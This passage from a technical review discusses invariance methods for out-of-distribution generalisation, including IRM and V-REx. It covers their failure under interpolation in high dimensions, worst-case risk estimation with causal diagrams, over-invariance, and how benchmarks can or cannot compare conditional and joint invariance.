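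Wald and colleagues prove that, for suitable signal strengths, any learning rule that separates the training data with a margin fixed in advance, however small, returns with 99% probability a classifier that errs at least half the time for some θ. The classifier μ_c is invariant and separates the data, but the data do not contain enough information to distinguish it from the many other classifiers that separate them equally well.

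This happens because, in high dimensions, the noise makes the training inputs almost perpendicular to one another. To get each example right, a classifier must then give some weight to that example's own input vector. If most of the examples come from an environment with θ = 1, their vectors all contain μ_s, and these μ_s contributions add up in the classifier's weights.

A two-stage method avoids the problem. It trains one classifier per environment on half of the data. It then uses the other half to choose a weighted sum of the two classifiers, under the invariance constraint that the mean prediction for the positive class must be the same in both environments. If θ is 1 in one environment and 0.5 in the other, weights of −0.5 and 1 cancel the spurious signal and keep half of the core signal. The second stage fits only these two weights, so the constraint is effective.

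In simulations with 800 examples from one environment and 100 from the other, Wald and colleagues compared ERM with IRMv1, V-REx, group DRO and two methods that match feature distributions. The invariance methods had much higher worst-case accuracy than ERM when the input had few dimensions. As the dimension grew, these methods began to fit the training data perfectly and their worst-case accuracy fell to ERM's level. The two-stage method did not fit the training data perfectly and kept its advantage.

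A test on bird images gave a similar result. Penalising differences in the false negative rate between land and water backgrounds worked until the classifier had about 1,000 features and could interpolate the training data. With the two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by 20% on average, regardless of the number of features.

In this model the common invariance criteria, including equal risks and matching features within each class, all amount to ignoring μ_s. Joint invariance of the classifier's output does too, because the class shares are fixed. The theorem therefore applies to all of them and cannot be used to rank them. It offers one explanation for experiments in which different penalties make little difference to a large network.

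### Comparisons across methods

The best-known such experiment is DomainBed. Kamath and colleagues reported in 2021 that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who created it, had found that ERM with the networks and data augmentation of the time was state of the art in domain generalisation. The later DomainBed results for V-REx, risk distribution matching and weighted risk invariance mostly lie within two percentage points of ERM. These results are weak evidence against the invariance principle, because they could also result from too few environments, interpolation, settings that suit one method better, or test environments that do not require invariance.

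#### The worst case instead of one test environment

A single test environment does not directly measure the worst-case risk. Jalaldoust, Bellot and Bareinboim (2025), in *Partial Transportability for Domain Generalization*, estimate it from the training data and a causal diagram. The diagram marks which variables may respond differently to their causes in the new environment. They fit neural networks to the training data to model how each variable arises, sharing across environments whatever the diagram marks as fixed. They then search over the free parts for the environment in which a given classifier has the highest risk. With unlimited data and an exact search, this gives the smallest upper limit on the risk that the data and the diagram allow.

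They applied this to Coloured MNIST, where only the process that colours the digits may change.

| Classifier | Estimated worst-case error rate |
|---|---|
| ERM | about 95% |
| Group DRO | 90% |
| IRM | 65% |
| Random guessing | 50% |
| Trained on grey digits | 25% |

IRM reduced the reliance on colour but did not remove it, and it did worse than guessing. Its performance also depends strongly on training details. If the worst case is a colour that is always wrong, then the usual test environment, where the colour is wrong 90% of the time, is a mixture of that case and one where the colour is always right. A network with a worst-case error of 65% would then misclassify at least 0.9 · 65%, or 58.5%, of the usual test digits. The IRM networks of Krueger and colleagues, whose experiments included some tuning on the test set, misclassified only 33%. Kamath and colleagues found that choosing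 IRMv1's settings from the training environments alone gave a test loss notably worse than the constant predictor's.

Jalaldoust and colleagues also search for the classifier with the lowest worst-case risk, alternating between finding the worst environment for the current classifier and retraining on all the environments found so far. On the digits, this reached an error rate of about 25%, the best possible. They note that the comparison with IRM is unfair because their method uses the causal diagram and the others cannot. The experiment included no method that enforces joint invariance, and the shape of the digits satisfies both criteria, so it measures how well methods find an invariance, not which invariance is better.

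One of their simulated examples bears more directly on the choice of criterion. A binary label depends on ten causes and some noise. A variable W shares that noise but is unreliable in new environments. Another variable, Z, copies the label 90% of the time and W otherwise.

| Classifier uses | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The causes and W | 1% | 4% | 49% |
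| The causes | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Z | 3% | 5% | 4% |

The classifier based on Z has lower risk in every environment than the one based on the causes, whose risk is the same everywhere. Z is wrong at most 10% of the time, because it copies the label in the other 90% of cases, whatever happens to W. But its error rate varies between environments, so a learner that required equal risks or joint invariance would reject it in favour of a predictor with at least four times its risk.

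#### Losing useful features

An invariance penalty may also discard stable features along with the unstable ones. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) call this over-invariance in *DivIL*. They define it as keeping only a subset of the stable features, one that predicts Y as well as the full set in training but differently in the test environment. To counter this, they add a second training objective that pulls together the representations of two altered copies of the same example and pushes apart those of different examples.

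Their evidence that the problem exists comes partly from a simulation with eight stable features, each with class means of ±10 and standard deviations from 0.1 to 5. IRMv1 and V-REx responded much more strongly to some of these features than to others. This shows that the methods use stable features unevenly, but not that uneven use does harm. A single feature with a standard deviation of 0.1 already identifies the class almost without error, so a network could ignore the other seven and lose nothing.

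The comparisons on benchmark data are more informative. The table shows accuracy in percent, except in the first row, which gives the average AUROC (times 100) over six drug-discovery datasets.

| Task | ERM | IRM | V-REx |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery, six datasets | 68.3 | 67.0 | 67.4 |
| Sentiment of sentences, as graphs | 82.8 | 82.3 | 82.4 |
| Coloured digits, as graphs | 25.7 | 19.2 | 14.9 |
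| Coloured digits, as images | 14.2 | 65.3 | 67.1 |

IRM and V-REx each scored below ERM on seven of the eight graph datasets, though many of the gaps are smaller than the variation between runs. On the images, both scored far above ERM. This reversal is striking because the image and graph digit tasks use similar data. Part of the difference may come from how the settings were chosen. For the images, Wang and colleagues kept the settings of the original IRM code, which Arjovsky and colleagues had chosen by looking at test performance. For the graphs, Wang and colleagues selected models by validation performance.

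IRM was 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points more accurate than ERM at judging whether one sentence follows from another in text from new sources. Adding the remedy raised IRM's accuracy on the coloured images from 65.3% to 66.4%, which is within the variation between runs.

Over-invariance should be a greater risk for joint invariance, which excludes any feature whose frequency varies between environments. Wang and colleagues did not test this, because none of the methods they compared enforces joint invariance.

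### What a benchmark can reveal

A benchmark can fail to show the benefit of an invariant predictor even when the method finds one. In the two-bit example with α = 0.25, ERM would have the lower error rate in any test environment where the colour was wrong in fewer than a quarter of the pictures, even though IRM had worked exactly as intended. A win for ERM on natural images may therefore mean that the invariance method failed, or that the shift was mild. Experiments on grey digits separate the two explanations by reporting the accuracy of a predictor that uses only the stable features, but nobody knows the stable features of most natural photographs.

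A test that distinguishes conditional from joint invariance needs at least two predictors that satisfy conditional invariance, and a change in how common the hard examples are. The two cues of Kamath and colleagues meet both requirements. The predictor based on X₁ is 60% accurate in every environment, while the one based on X₂ is 63% accurate at θ = −0.1 and 51% accurate at θ = 0.3. In a benchmark that trained at θ = −0.1 and tested at θ = 0.3, the jointly invariant predictor, X₁, would therefore be nine percentage points more accurate.

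A benchmark built on the two camera types with opposite mistakes would favour conditional invariance. PACS cannot fairly compare the two criteria because its class frequencies rule out joint invariance. On the usual version of Coloured MNIST, both criteria select the same predictor.
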